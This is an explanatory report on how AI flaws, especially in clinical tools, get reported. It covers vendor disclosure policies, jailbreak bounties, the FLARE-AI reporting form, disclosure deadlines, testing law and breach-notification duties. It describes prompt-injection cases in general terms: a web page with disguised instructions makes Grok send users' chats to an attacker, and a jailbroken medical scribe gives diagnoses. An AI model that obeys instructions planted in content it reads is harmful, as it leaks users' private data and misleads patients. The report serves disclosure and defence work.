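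A vendor that doesn't mention prompt injection may still accept a report of it. Piao and colleagues call 115 vendors "silent" because they take security reports but haven't updated their policies for AI. One is Cursor, a coding tool whose maker has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Another 103 vendors are "restrictive". Most of these have no reporting channel, and seven refuse reports about AI. The restrictive vendors include Otter, apparently the company whose meeting assistant transcribed the Ontario physicians' discussion of patients.

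The remaining 46 vendors are "proactive", meaning they tell researchers what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively support such reports, for example by explaining which flaws count or publishing testing guides. Another 29 mostly just add AI products or attacks to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.

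Gartner's lists favour established products, so the study provides little evidence about small firms that make specialised clinical tools. Piao and colleagues' preliminary look at smaller vendors suggests that these vendors' policies do not yet address AI flaws.

### Why vendors turn reports away

Vendors most often exclude an AI flaw because it has no demonstrable effect on security, a reason eight of them gave. Seven say the behaviour is normal for a language model, five that nobody can reproduce it consistently, four that the risk is low enough to accept, and two that they can't fix it directly. Google adds that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it.

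Some of these reasons are better than others. A flaw that appears in 12 of 100 trials is reproducible enough, as long as the report gives the rate. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends including such figures in every report about a model's output. Google's point about sessions is fair for an ordinary chatbot but fails when a product stores its output or passes it on, as Doctronic's did with the false opioid dose. A flaw that a vendor can't fix directly may not suit a bounty, but the vendor still needs to know about it to limit the damage.

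Piao and colleagues describe a broader reply, that the outcome of an attack matters more than its mechanism. If an attacker can read another customer's records, the vendor should fix the problem whether the attack used a database command or a prompt to a model. On this view, AI flaws fit into existing policies and need no special category. The policies seem consistent with this view, because they accepted 91% of the flaws they defined by the security goal at stake, such as protecting data or keeping accounts separate.

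That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a flaw described as "unauthorised access to data" is serious by definition. But researchers can still use the argument when they write reports. A vendor might reject a report titled "jailbreak" but accept the same finding described as "a patient can put a false dose into a note that a doctor reads".

The argument works less well for harms that involve no security breach, such as a medical chatbot recommending a dangerous dose to an honest user. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, yet only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems under their disclosure policies. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because a chatbot's offensive remark makes an easier story than a stolen database. Piao and colleagues want vendors to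 track these harms through a dedicated channel, but don't argue that vendors should pay bounties for reporting them.

### What the largest developers accept

The policies in the study date from August 2025 or earlier, and vendors revise them often. Piao and colleagues traced 205 AI-related changes through archived pages and published changelogs. (Their earliest dates need some caution, since they place a note by the software company Asana about "prompt injection" in 2020, about two years before the term came into use.)

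*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives a more recent account of the rules for jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, so both would benefit from the better channels they call for. The table combines their August 2026 account with details from Longpre and colleagues.

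| Developer | Jailbreaks | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; selected applicants only, under a non-disclosure agreement | Security flaws, through Bugcrowd |
| Anthropic | A similar bounty, plus an open, unpaid programme for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that assist cyberattacks | Security flaws, through HackerOne |
| Google | Excluded; users can flag an answer inside the product | Security flaws, including three of the four types of prompt attack that Google defines |
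| Meta | Excluded | Mainly traditional security flaws |
| xAI | Excluded from the bounty; an email address for "model issues" | Mainly traditional security flaws |

Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in Piao and colleagues' study and had a separate severity scale for AI flaws. In practice, it accepts reports of prompt injection that leads to data theft, as its fixes to Copilot show.

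An email address for reports is of little use if nobody answers. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's feedback button lets a user flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it.

The non-disclosure agreements are a harder issue. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants to reveal a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after it is fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding. Secrecy is sensible for a method that extracts weapon instructions, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a participant may not be free to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. They propose that researchers keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but be allowed to warn governments and other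 developers immediately, and to describe the finding in general terms later.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks requires no non-disclosure agreement, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and allows them to tell other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended over its cyber capabilities. The programme shows that a leading developer can accept jailbreak reports without preventing researchers from discussing them.

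### One report for several recipients

One flaw can affect many companies, because many products share a model and different models often share weaknesses. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had between 7 fields (OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd) and 53 (MITRE ATLAS), and between 4 and 20 fields were compulsory. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight of the organisations coordinated with others after receiving a report, but there was little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

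The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 about early versions of its own system, FLARE-AI. People who submit reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. The resulting form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those relevant to the case.

Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first indicates whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and takes no report, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. The software then produces a machine-readable report and preselects developers, coordinators and databases that should probably receive it.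 The reporter can change that selection, or download the report and send it independently. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

The website is live but so far mostly a demonstration. When it launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design, but that does not mean they agreed to receive its reports.

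CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the clearest commitment. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the centre's platform for coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC experts review each report and contact the affected vendors if it merits action. They can also issue CVE numbers.

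French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that CISA launched a replacement for VINCE on 17 September and now hosts the system itself. It is unclear whether FLARE-AI, which connected to VINCE, also connects to the replacement.

No one has shown that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner, either. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, but this tested only whether the form was easy to use. Making reports easier to send could even slow fixes down, and some of the researchers warned of a flood of near-identical reports. Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that AI has already made possible flaws easy to find, so the bottleneck is working out which ones are real. If so, FLARE-AI's most valuable feature may be the evidence it asks for, though sending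 that evidence to ten recipients at once helps only if they have time to read it.

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes an August proposal for organisations to share details of AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. This would be better suited to a company whose own AI agent has misbehaved than to an outsider who has found a flaw in someone else's product.

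### A Grok flaw that stayed open

Even a well-delivered report does no good if the vendor doesn't act on it. On 3 June 2026, the security company Adversa AI told xAI that a web page could make Grok leak a user's chats. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks Grok to summarise a page that contains disguised instructions. Grok follows them and sends the user's data to the attacker, without the user clicking anything or seeing a warning. As in the Copilot attacks, the product followed instructions in an outsider's text, and no control stopped private data from leaving.

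Adversa reported the flaw to xAI directly and through the company's bounty programme on HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa followed up on 4 and 10 August and got no reply. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published its account the next day, 78 days after the first report. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), citing Ars Technica, also reported that Grok was still leaking data.

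xAI gave Adversa no reason for its silence. Its bounty program excludes "model issues", and someone at the company may have put the report in that category even though it concerned the theft of users' data. The company was called SpaceXSI by November, according to *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026).

xAI had also dismissed similar reports before. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes a 2024 case in which hidden instructions in an image made Grok leak information about the user. The researcher reproduced the leak with three volunteers, but xAI closed the report because it saw no practical impact. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, a commentary on that post, quotes the researcher as saying that xAI had marked all the reported issues "Informational". The researcher gave this as the reason for publishing.

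Adversa found that the same technique could make Google's Gemini produce content it normally refuses, but it did not tell Google, because Google's programme excludes jailbreaks. This is a drawback of judging reports purely by outcome. Because the technique had only produced forbidden text in Gemini, Google got no private warning about a method that was stealing data from a competitor's product. The attack worked much less often on Gemini by August, but Adversa couldn't tell why.

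Public records of such cases also need careful reading. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes the flaw as directly linked to harm. However, an AI wrote the summary, and Adversa published a demonstration.

### Whether to publish before a fix

Researchers usually give a vendor a deadline so that it can't delay publication indefinitely by doing nothing. CERT/CC traditionally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common standard.

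| Deadline or case | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|
| Mindgard and Doctronic | 39 days, with no confirmed fix |
| CERT/CC's usual deadline | 45 days |
| HiddenLayer's usual deadline | 60 days, or 90 with an extension |
| Adversa AI and Grok | 78 days, with no fix |
| Project Zero's usual deadline | 90 days |
| Varonis and CoSnitch | About eight months, on the day of the fix |

Deadlines like these originated with software that customers install, where the vendor has to write a fix and then thousands of organisations have to apply it. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so xAI could have protected everyone at once, which is an argument for a shorter deadline. A weakness in how a model handles instructions may take longer to fix than a coding error, but xAI could have stopped the theft without fixing it. It could have blocked Grok from contacting unfamiliar addresses after reading an outside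 page, or at least required the user's approval first.

The case for waiting is that publication tells attackers about a flaw that users can't fix. People who want to steal data may well read a security company's blog, which most Grok users will never see. Varonis waited about eight months for Microsoft to fix CoSnitch, and nobody is known to have exploited the flaw during that time. If Varonis had published after 90 days, the attack would have been public for about five months before the fix.

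The case for publishing is that secrecy protects users only until someone else finds the flaw. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, thinks this protection has mostly gone, because attackers can ask their own AI models to look for flaws and no longer need to wait for a researcher's account. If he is right, a long embargo mainly stops users from learning about the flaw. Publication also puts pressure on a vendor that has stopped replying, and lets other companies check their own products.

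Valsorda writes about open-source software, where anyone can give the code to a model. Attackers can't read Grok's server code, though they can experiment with the product, as Adversa did. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) takes the opposing view in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, arguing that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. The Grok case shows the limits of that position too, because such a process requires a vendor that responds to reports.

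Adversa's timing seems defensible, since it had waited well beyond CERT/CC's 45 days, followed up twice, and seen no sign that a longer wait would produce a fix. The amount of detail it published is more questionable. Adversa withheld its working payloads, but it explained the technique thoroughly enough that a skilled attacker could probably rebuild them. Grok's users needed to know only that they shouldn't let it read untrusted pages, and other vendors could have received the rest privately. Adversa also had a commercial reason to publish more detail, because it used the write-up to promote its own security platform, which it says blocks the attack in coding agents.

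A finder who wants to warn users without helping attackers can publish in two stages. The first notice names the product, describes the risk and tells users how to avoid it. The technical account follows after a fix or a second deadline. This won't always work, because a good hint may be all an attacker with an AI model needs, but it warns users when the vendor's silence has become the main problem.

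### The legal risk of testing

A vendor can respond to a report with a lawyer's letter instead of a fix. Terms of service often forbid things testers do, such as sending automated queries or trying to obtain harmful answers. A tester who breaches these terms may lose an account or face a civil claim. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for vendors, is among those concerned that broad readings of the terms discourage people from looking for flaws.

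Criminal charges are more frightening, though probably less likely for most AI testing. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access by entering parts of a system that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose. Someone who types a jailbreak into their own account therefore probably doesn't break this law, although the court left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits. Opening other patients' conversations on a chatbot's server carries more risk, even if the server doesn't require a password.

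The Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith research since 2022, but it can change that policy, and the wording concerns security flaws. The policy doesn't clearly cover a researcher who checks whether a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses to honest users, because that is a safety flaw. Such work may matter more to patients than finding a leaked system prompt.

Copyright law adds further uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and the US government considers exemptions every three years. One exemption already covers security research on software. In October 2024, the government refused a new one for red teaming of generative AI, which would have protected researchers who bypass such locks to test for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office concluded that the obstacles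 to this research came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from the ban. The refusal did not make AI red teaming illegal, but it remains unclear whether researchers may legally get around a vendor's technical restrictions.

A vendor can settle much of this in advance by promising researchers safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found such promises in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't, or about 54 of the 264 vendors in total. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the promise may not apply to jailbreaks that the vendor has excluded from its programme. An exclusion can therefore leave a researcher without legal protection or payment.

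HackerOne published a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A vendor that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. This helps with testing that older promises, written for conventional security flaws, may not cover. But it binds only the vendors that adopt it, and only for systems they control. If a clinic's scribe runs on another company's model, the scribe vendor can't promise that the model's developer won't object. Some programmes on HackerOne's platform may also not include it.

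Where no safe harbour exists, a researcher can ask the vendor for written permission before testing, though this is harder when the vendor lists no public contact. The vendor can give permission in a short email that names the product, the permitted methods and the accounts the researcher will use.

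## Who must be told when the flawed tool is clinical

A vendor's fix usually can't undo what its product has already done in a clinic. If an AI scribe has written a wrong dose into a patient's notes, the error stays there until the hospital finds and corrects it. If the scribe has leaked the keys that connect it to a record system, the supplier of that system may have to cancel them. The fault may also lie outside the vendor's part of the system. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, point out that AI medical devices often combine equipment from several companies, and that patients or healthcare providers may do the final assembly.

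| Party | What it can do about a flaw | How a researcher can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Fix the product and check the logs | A security contact, if there is one |
| Hospital or clinic | Switch the tool off, correct notes, tell patients | Its security or privacy office, if the researcher knows it is a customer |
| Clinicians | Check drafts more carefully | Mostly through their employer |
| Record-system supplier | Cancel keys and block the connection | Its own security contact |
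| Regulator | Investigate, and sometimes order changes | Public reporting forms |
| Patients | Check their records, watch for misuse of their data | Only through the clinic or by publishing |

Often only the vendor has the full list of customers. HiddenLayer reported that a flaw in the scribe it studied exposed records of every customer organisation, but using such records to warn clinics would mean using data the researcher was never meant to have. The case studies on a vendor's website are a safer source of names. A warning sent before the flaw is fixed can leak, so it should name the product and the feature to switch off, but not explain how to exploit the flaw.

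### When a scribe is a medical device

Many formal duties to report a flaw apply only if the tool is a medical device. Whether it is one depends on its intended purpose, which regulators judge largely from what the manufacturer says about the tool.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 2026). It judges that intent from the labelling, instructions and promotional material. A scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to check is not a device, but the same scribe becomes one if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Software with a button for suggested diagnoses is a device even if it carries a disclaimer.

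In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that similar tools could face different rules because of how they are marketed. It also argues that a summary is never neutral, because the software selects what is important enough to include. Suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a low-risk device to join the NHS's supplier list, so the guidance loosened the rules in practice. A month later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England had found such errors, and that none of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a device.

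Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), uses much the same examples but also considers how a reasonable user would use a scribe, given its design, functions and presentation. *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (Braue, 2026) describes the TGA's review of 12 widely used scribes from companies including Heidi, Microsoft and Lyrebird. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two needed more information and two were probably not devices. In August, a TGA official said the agency was moving from discussion to enforcement against suppliers that had not sought approval (*TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, The Medical Republic, 2026).

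The United States is more permissive about tools for professionals. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional review the basis for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its reading of these criteria in January 2026. It now also plans to ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nevertheless says the revision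 falls short of a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

New Zealand's Medicines Act also defines a device by its therapeutic purpose, but the regulator, Medsafe, does not approve devices before sale. Suppliers enter them in a national database. The EU's Medical Device Regulation uses an intended-purpose test like Britain's and puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it.

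| | Scribe that only drafts notes | Scribe that suggests diagnoses to a clinician | Chatbot that offers patients a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Normally not a device | May escape device rules if the clinician can check the reasoning | Generally a device |
| Australia | Not a device | A device, sometimes exempt from registration | Probably a device |
| New Zealand | Probably not a device | Probably a device, listed but not approved | Probably a device |
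| UK | Not a device | A device, often class IIa | A device, probably class IIa |
| EU | Normally not a device | A device, class IIa or higher | A device, class IIa or higher |

Regulators tend to be stricter about chatbots for patients, who are less able than doctors to spot bad advice. The US exclusion covers support for professionals, and the CITI Program, which trains researchers, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as generally "device territory". In Britain, the MHRA may treat a product for lay users as making a direct diagnosis even if the diagnosis is only indicative. A chatbot that only explains approved leaflets, as the one Madrid-García and Rujas examined was meant to do, has a stronger case for being treated as a source of reference information. Australia makes an exception for digital mental health tools, which it excludes from the device rules. The TGA itself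 considers this exclusion inappropriate, according to MinterEllison's *TGA publishes consultation findings*.

These positions may change. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations for a future British framework in September.

### Whether a jailbreak reveals a medical device

Mindgard concluded that New Zealand's health service had very likely misclassified Heidi's scribe. The scribe gave a diagnosis after accepting replacement instructions. Mindgard argues that a model was always able to do anything it does when jailbroken, so the ability to diagnose is an "undisclosed feature". Because a scribe that can diagnose or recommend treatment probably has to be classed as a device, Mindgard reasons that Heidi's scribe was probably a device all along.

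The claim about capability is mostly right. Three prompts don't teach a model medicine, so the knowledge must have been there already.

The problem is inferring a product's classification from its capability. Under the intended-purpose test, what the underlying model could do matters little. In guidance published four months after Mindgard's article, the MHRA notes that products built on general-purpose models sometimes perform outside their intended purpose, and that misuse and unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". If capability were enough, nearly every scribe built on a large language model would be a medical device, and so would ChatGPT. That isn't the current law in Britain, and Mindgard gives little reason to think it is the law in New Zealand, since the legal passage it quotes is about Australia.

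The scribe's refusal before the jailbreak also helps Heidi's case, since a product with a purely administrative purpose should refuse. But a single refusal doesn't prove much.

Mindgard can argue more convincingly that Heidi did too little to prevent foreseeable misuse than that its scribe was in the wrong legal category. Both the MHRA and the TGA expect manufacturers to reduce the risk of reasonably foreseeable misuse through design before they rely on warnings. Heidi evidently foresaw that doctors might ask for a diagnosis, because its system prompt forbade one. That rule was a real safeguard but a weak one, so Mindgard has decent evidence that it was inadequate.

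The duty to design against misuse comes mainly from device law, and the MHRA's guidance does not cover products that are not devices. Buyers can fill part of this gap. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that users may be able to push a scribe beyond its purpose, even unintentionally, and requires listed suppliers to add safeguards against this. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in an unregulated scribe may get further by telling the hospital that the flaw breaches a purchasing requirement than by telling a regulator that the scribe is an illegal device.

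A misclassification complaint would need different evidence. The researcher could save the vendor's advertising, list any features that offer suggestions, and make ordinary requests with no manipulation, over enough trials to show how often the scribe offers an unrequested diagnosis. Australia's regulator, the TGA, had heard of scribes proposing diagnoses in normal use, according to *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, from the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners. Such behaviour is far stronger evidence than a jailbreak because it shows what the product does for a reasonable user. The TGA accepts these reports from anyone through an online form and asks for screenshots. Braue gives only totals from the TGA's review, so it is unclear whether Heidi's product was among the eight that looked like devices.

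### What device makers have to do

A researcher can expect more from a product's maker if the product is a medical device. Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company seeking FDA authorisation for such a device must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must also provide a list of the device's software components, which would help show whether the device used a faulty PDF library like the one HiddenLayer describes.

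The FDA's cybersecurity guidance asks companies applying for device authorisation to describe their disclosure process, how quickly they will develop patches and how they will tell customers. Because these duties come with the application, they don't cover an AI scribe that doesn't count as a medical device, and they generally don't cover a low-risk device that is exempt from premarket review.

Separate FDA guidance from 2016 covers products already on sale. When a vulnerability poses an unacceptable risk to patients, the maker should tell customers within 30 days of learning about it and fix it within 60. A maker that meets both deadlines and belongs to a group for sharing security information generally doesn't have to report the correction to the FDA, as long as the flaw has caused no known deaths or serious injuries. But the guidance defines patient harm as physical injury or damage to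 health and explicitly excludes loss of confidential information. The procedure would therefore cover a flaw that changes a dose but might not cover one that exposes every transcript on a device maker's server.

Researchers can also report a flaw to CISA, which contacts the vendor. If the vendor doesn't respond, CISA may disclose the flaw as early as 45 days after its first attempt to make contact. Its medical advisories name the product, the affected versions, the severity of the flaw and the available protections, but they don't oblige the vendor to fix anything. CISA has also issued these advisories for hospital management software, such as OpenClinic GA in 2020, so it may help even if a scribe isn't classed as a medical device.

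In the EU, medical device makers must report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death, a serious decline in health or a serious threat to public health. Makers usually have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. If hidden text made an AI scribe regulated as a medical device write down a dangerous dose, the incident could be reportable even if a doctor caught the error in time. Leaked transcripts normally wouldn't be reportable, because they harm privacy rather than health.

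Britain's definition of a serious incident is similar, and NHS England expects hospitals to report concerns about devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Hospitals also record safety problems in their own incident systems, which feed a national database. For an unregulated scribe, those hospital reports may be the main record that anything went wrong.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

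Two newer EU laws sound as if they should cover a flawed clinical tool, but in most cases they don't yet.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The law excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, so it doesn't apply to a scribe that counts as a medical device. Other scribes may be covered, depending on how the vendor supplies them. An app installed on a phone or computer counts as a product under the law, along with the vendor's servers that the app needs to work. A scribe that runs only as a website probably isn't covered.

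Even for a covered scribe, a researcher's report doesn't trigger the 24-hour duty by itself. The duty concerns malicious exploitation and severe security incidents, and according to the law's recitals, mandatory notification should not apply to flaws found through good-faith testing. The vendor still has to find out whether anyone has already exploited the flaw maliciously. Anyone can also voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team or to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is useful when a vendor has no working contact.

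The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, which generally means class IIa or above. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these devices to 2 August 2028. The Act also classes systems as high-risk if their use is on a list, and the duties for those systems start on 2 December 2027. The list includes triaging emergency patients but not drafting notes. The high-risk duties, including the duty to report serious incidents, would therefore probably not apply to a scribe without diagnostic functions, even after both dates.

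### When exposed health data is a breach

Data protection law applies whether or not the tool is a device, and for leaked transcripts it does most of the work.

Under HIPAA, a breach occurs when someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses unencrypted patient data in a way that the rules don't permit and that compromises the data's privacy or security. The law presumes that impermissible access is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data was compromised. Its assessment must cover how sensitive and identifiable the data was, who received it, whether anyone viewed or acquired it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

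A researcher's access counts as access by an unauthorised person even when the researcher means well, though good intentions do affect the risk assessment. If the researcher opened one transcript, deleted it and confirms this in writing, the vendor has some basis for concluding that this access did little harm. Nobody can give a similar assurance about strangers who may have found the same flaw. The vendor needs logs to check for such access, and without them it will have trouble showing that the probability of compromise was low.

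HIPAA doesn't normally cover a chatbot that a company offers directly to the public. The Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule may apply instead if the product keeps a personal health record for its users, but a chatbot that stores only questions might fall under neither.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has fewer gaps of this kind. A personal data breach includes any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it. The organisation responsible for the data (the controller) must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. Data can still be covered after names are removed, so the GDPR could apply to the stored chats that Madrid-García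 and Rujas opened if a patient was identifiable from the details.

A security flaw is not automatically a data breach. If a researcher reports only that a key is readable, the controller can briefly investigate whether anyone used it. If the researcher sends proof that they opened a real patient's transcript, the controller has clear evidence of unauthorised access, and the 72 hours begin. Copying transcripts can also give the researcher duties under the GDPR, because it involves processing health data.

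More than one organisation can be held accountable for the same breach. The Otago Daily Times reported in *Manage My Health and HNZ on notice after data breach* that New Zealand's privacy commissioner had put both a patient portal company and the national health service on notice.

### One leak on both sides of the Atlantic

Suppose a scribe that only drafts notes has a flaw that exposes two weeks of transcripts, much as HiddenLayer described. Its customers include a clinic in Ohio and a hospital in Ireland. At 9 a.m. on 1 March, a researcher sends the vendor proof, including one transcript from each customer. The vendor can't rule out that others have read the rest.

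In the US, the vendor is a business associate of the clinic and has to notify it without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at most. The clinic then has up to 60 days of its own to tell patients. Its period normally starts when the vendor notifies it, unless the vendor is legally the clinic's agent, in which case the vendor's knowledge counts as the clinic's from the start. If the vendor took all 60 days, and had a good reason to, the dates would be:

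> vendor learns of the breach: 1 March
>
> vendor's last day to tell the clinic: 30 April
>
> clinic's last day to tell patients: 29 June

In Ireland, the vendor processes data for the hospital, which is the controller. The GDPR requires the vendor to tell the hospital of a personal data breach "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours. If the vendor tells the hospital at 9 a.m. on 3 March, the hospital has until 9 a.m. on 6 March to notify the Irish authority.

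| Who must be told | Ohio clinic | Irish hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic or hospital, by the vendor | By 30 April at the latest | Without undue delay |
| Health department or data protection authority | By 29 June for 500 patients or more; otherwise within 60 days of the year's end | By 6 March |
| Patients | By 29 June at the latest | Without undue delay, since the risk is probably high |
| News media | By 29 June if over 500 residents of one state are affected | No general duty |
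| Device regulator | No duty, because the scribe is not a device | No duty, for the same reason |
| Cybersecurity agency | No duty under the device rules | Vendor must warn within 24 hours of learning of active exploitation, if the scribe is a covered product |
| Record-system supplier | Only if a contract requires it | Only if a contract requires it |

The American thresholds apply to each clinic separately. A leak of four million transcripts could count as a small breach for a clinic with 300 affected patients, and that clinic could wait until the following year to report it to the government. Contracts and state laws often set shorter deadlines. California, for example, gives licensed clinics and hospitals 15 business days. In the EU, a vendor that uses transcripts for its own purposes, such as training a model, may be a controller for that use, with its own 72-hour reporting period starting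 on 1 March.

The lack of a duty to tell the record-system supplier is a weakness. If the flaw also exposed the keys to a connection with the hospital's records, the supplier could cut off an attacker within minutes, but it may learn of the leak only if someone thinks to tell it.

The researcher has no general duty under these laws to notify the clinic, the patients or any authority. The patients therefore depend on the vendor, which may prefer to say nothing. A researcher who gets no answer can complain to the US health department's civil rights office, which enforces HIPAA, or to a European data protection authority. Contacting a known customer of the vendor may be faster. A clinic learns of the breach when it receives clear evidence about its own patients, so its deadline starts then, even if the vendor never contacts it.
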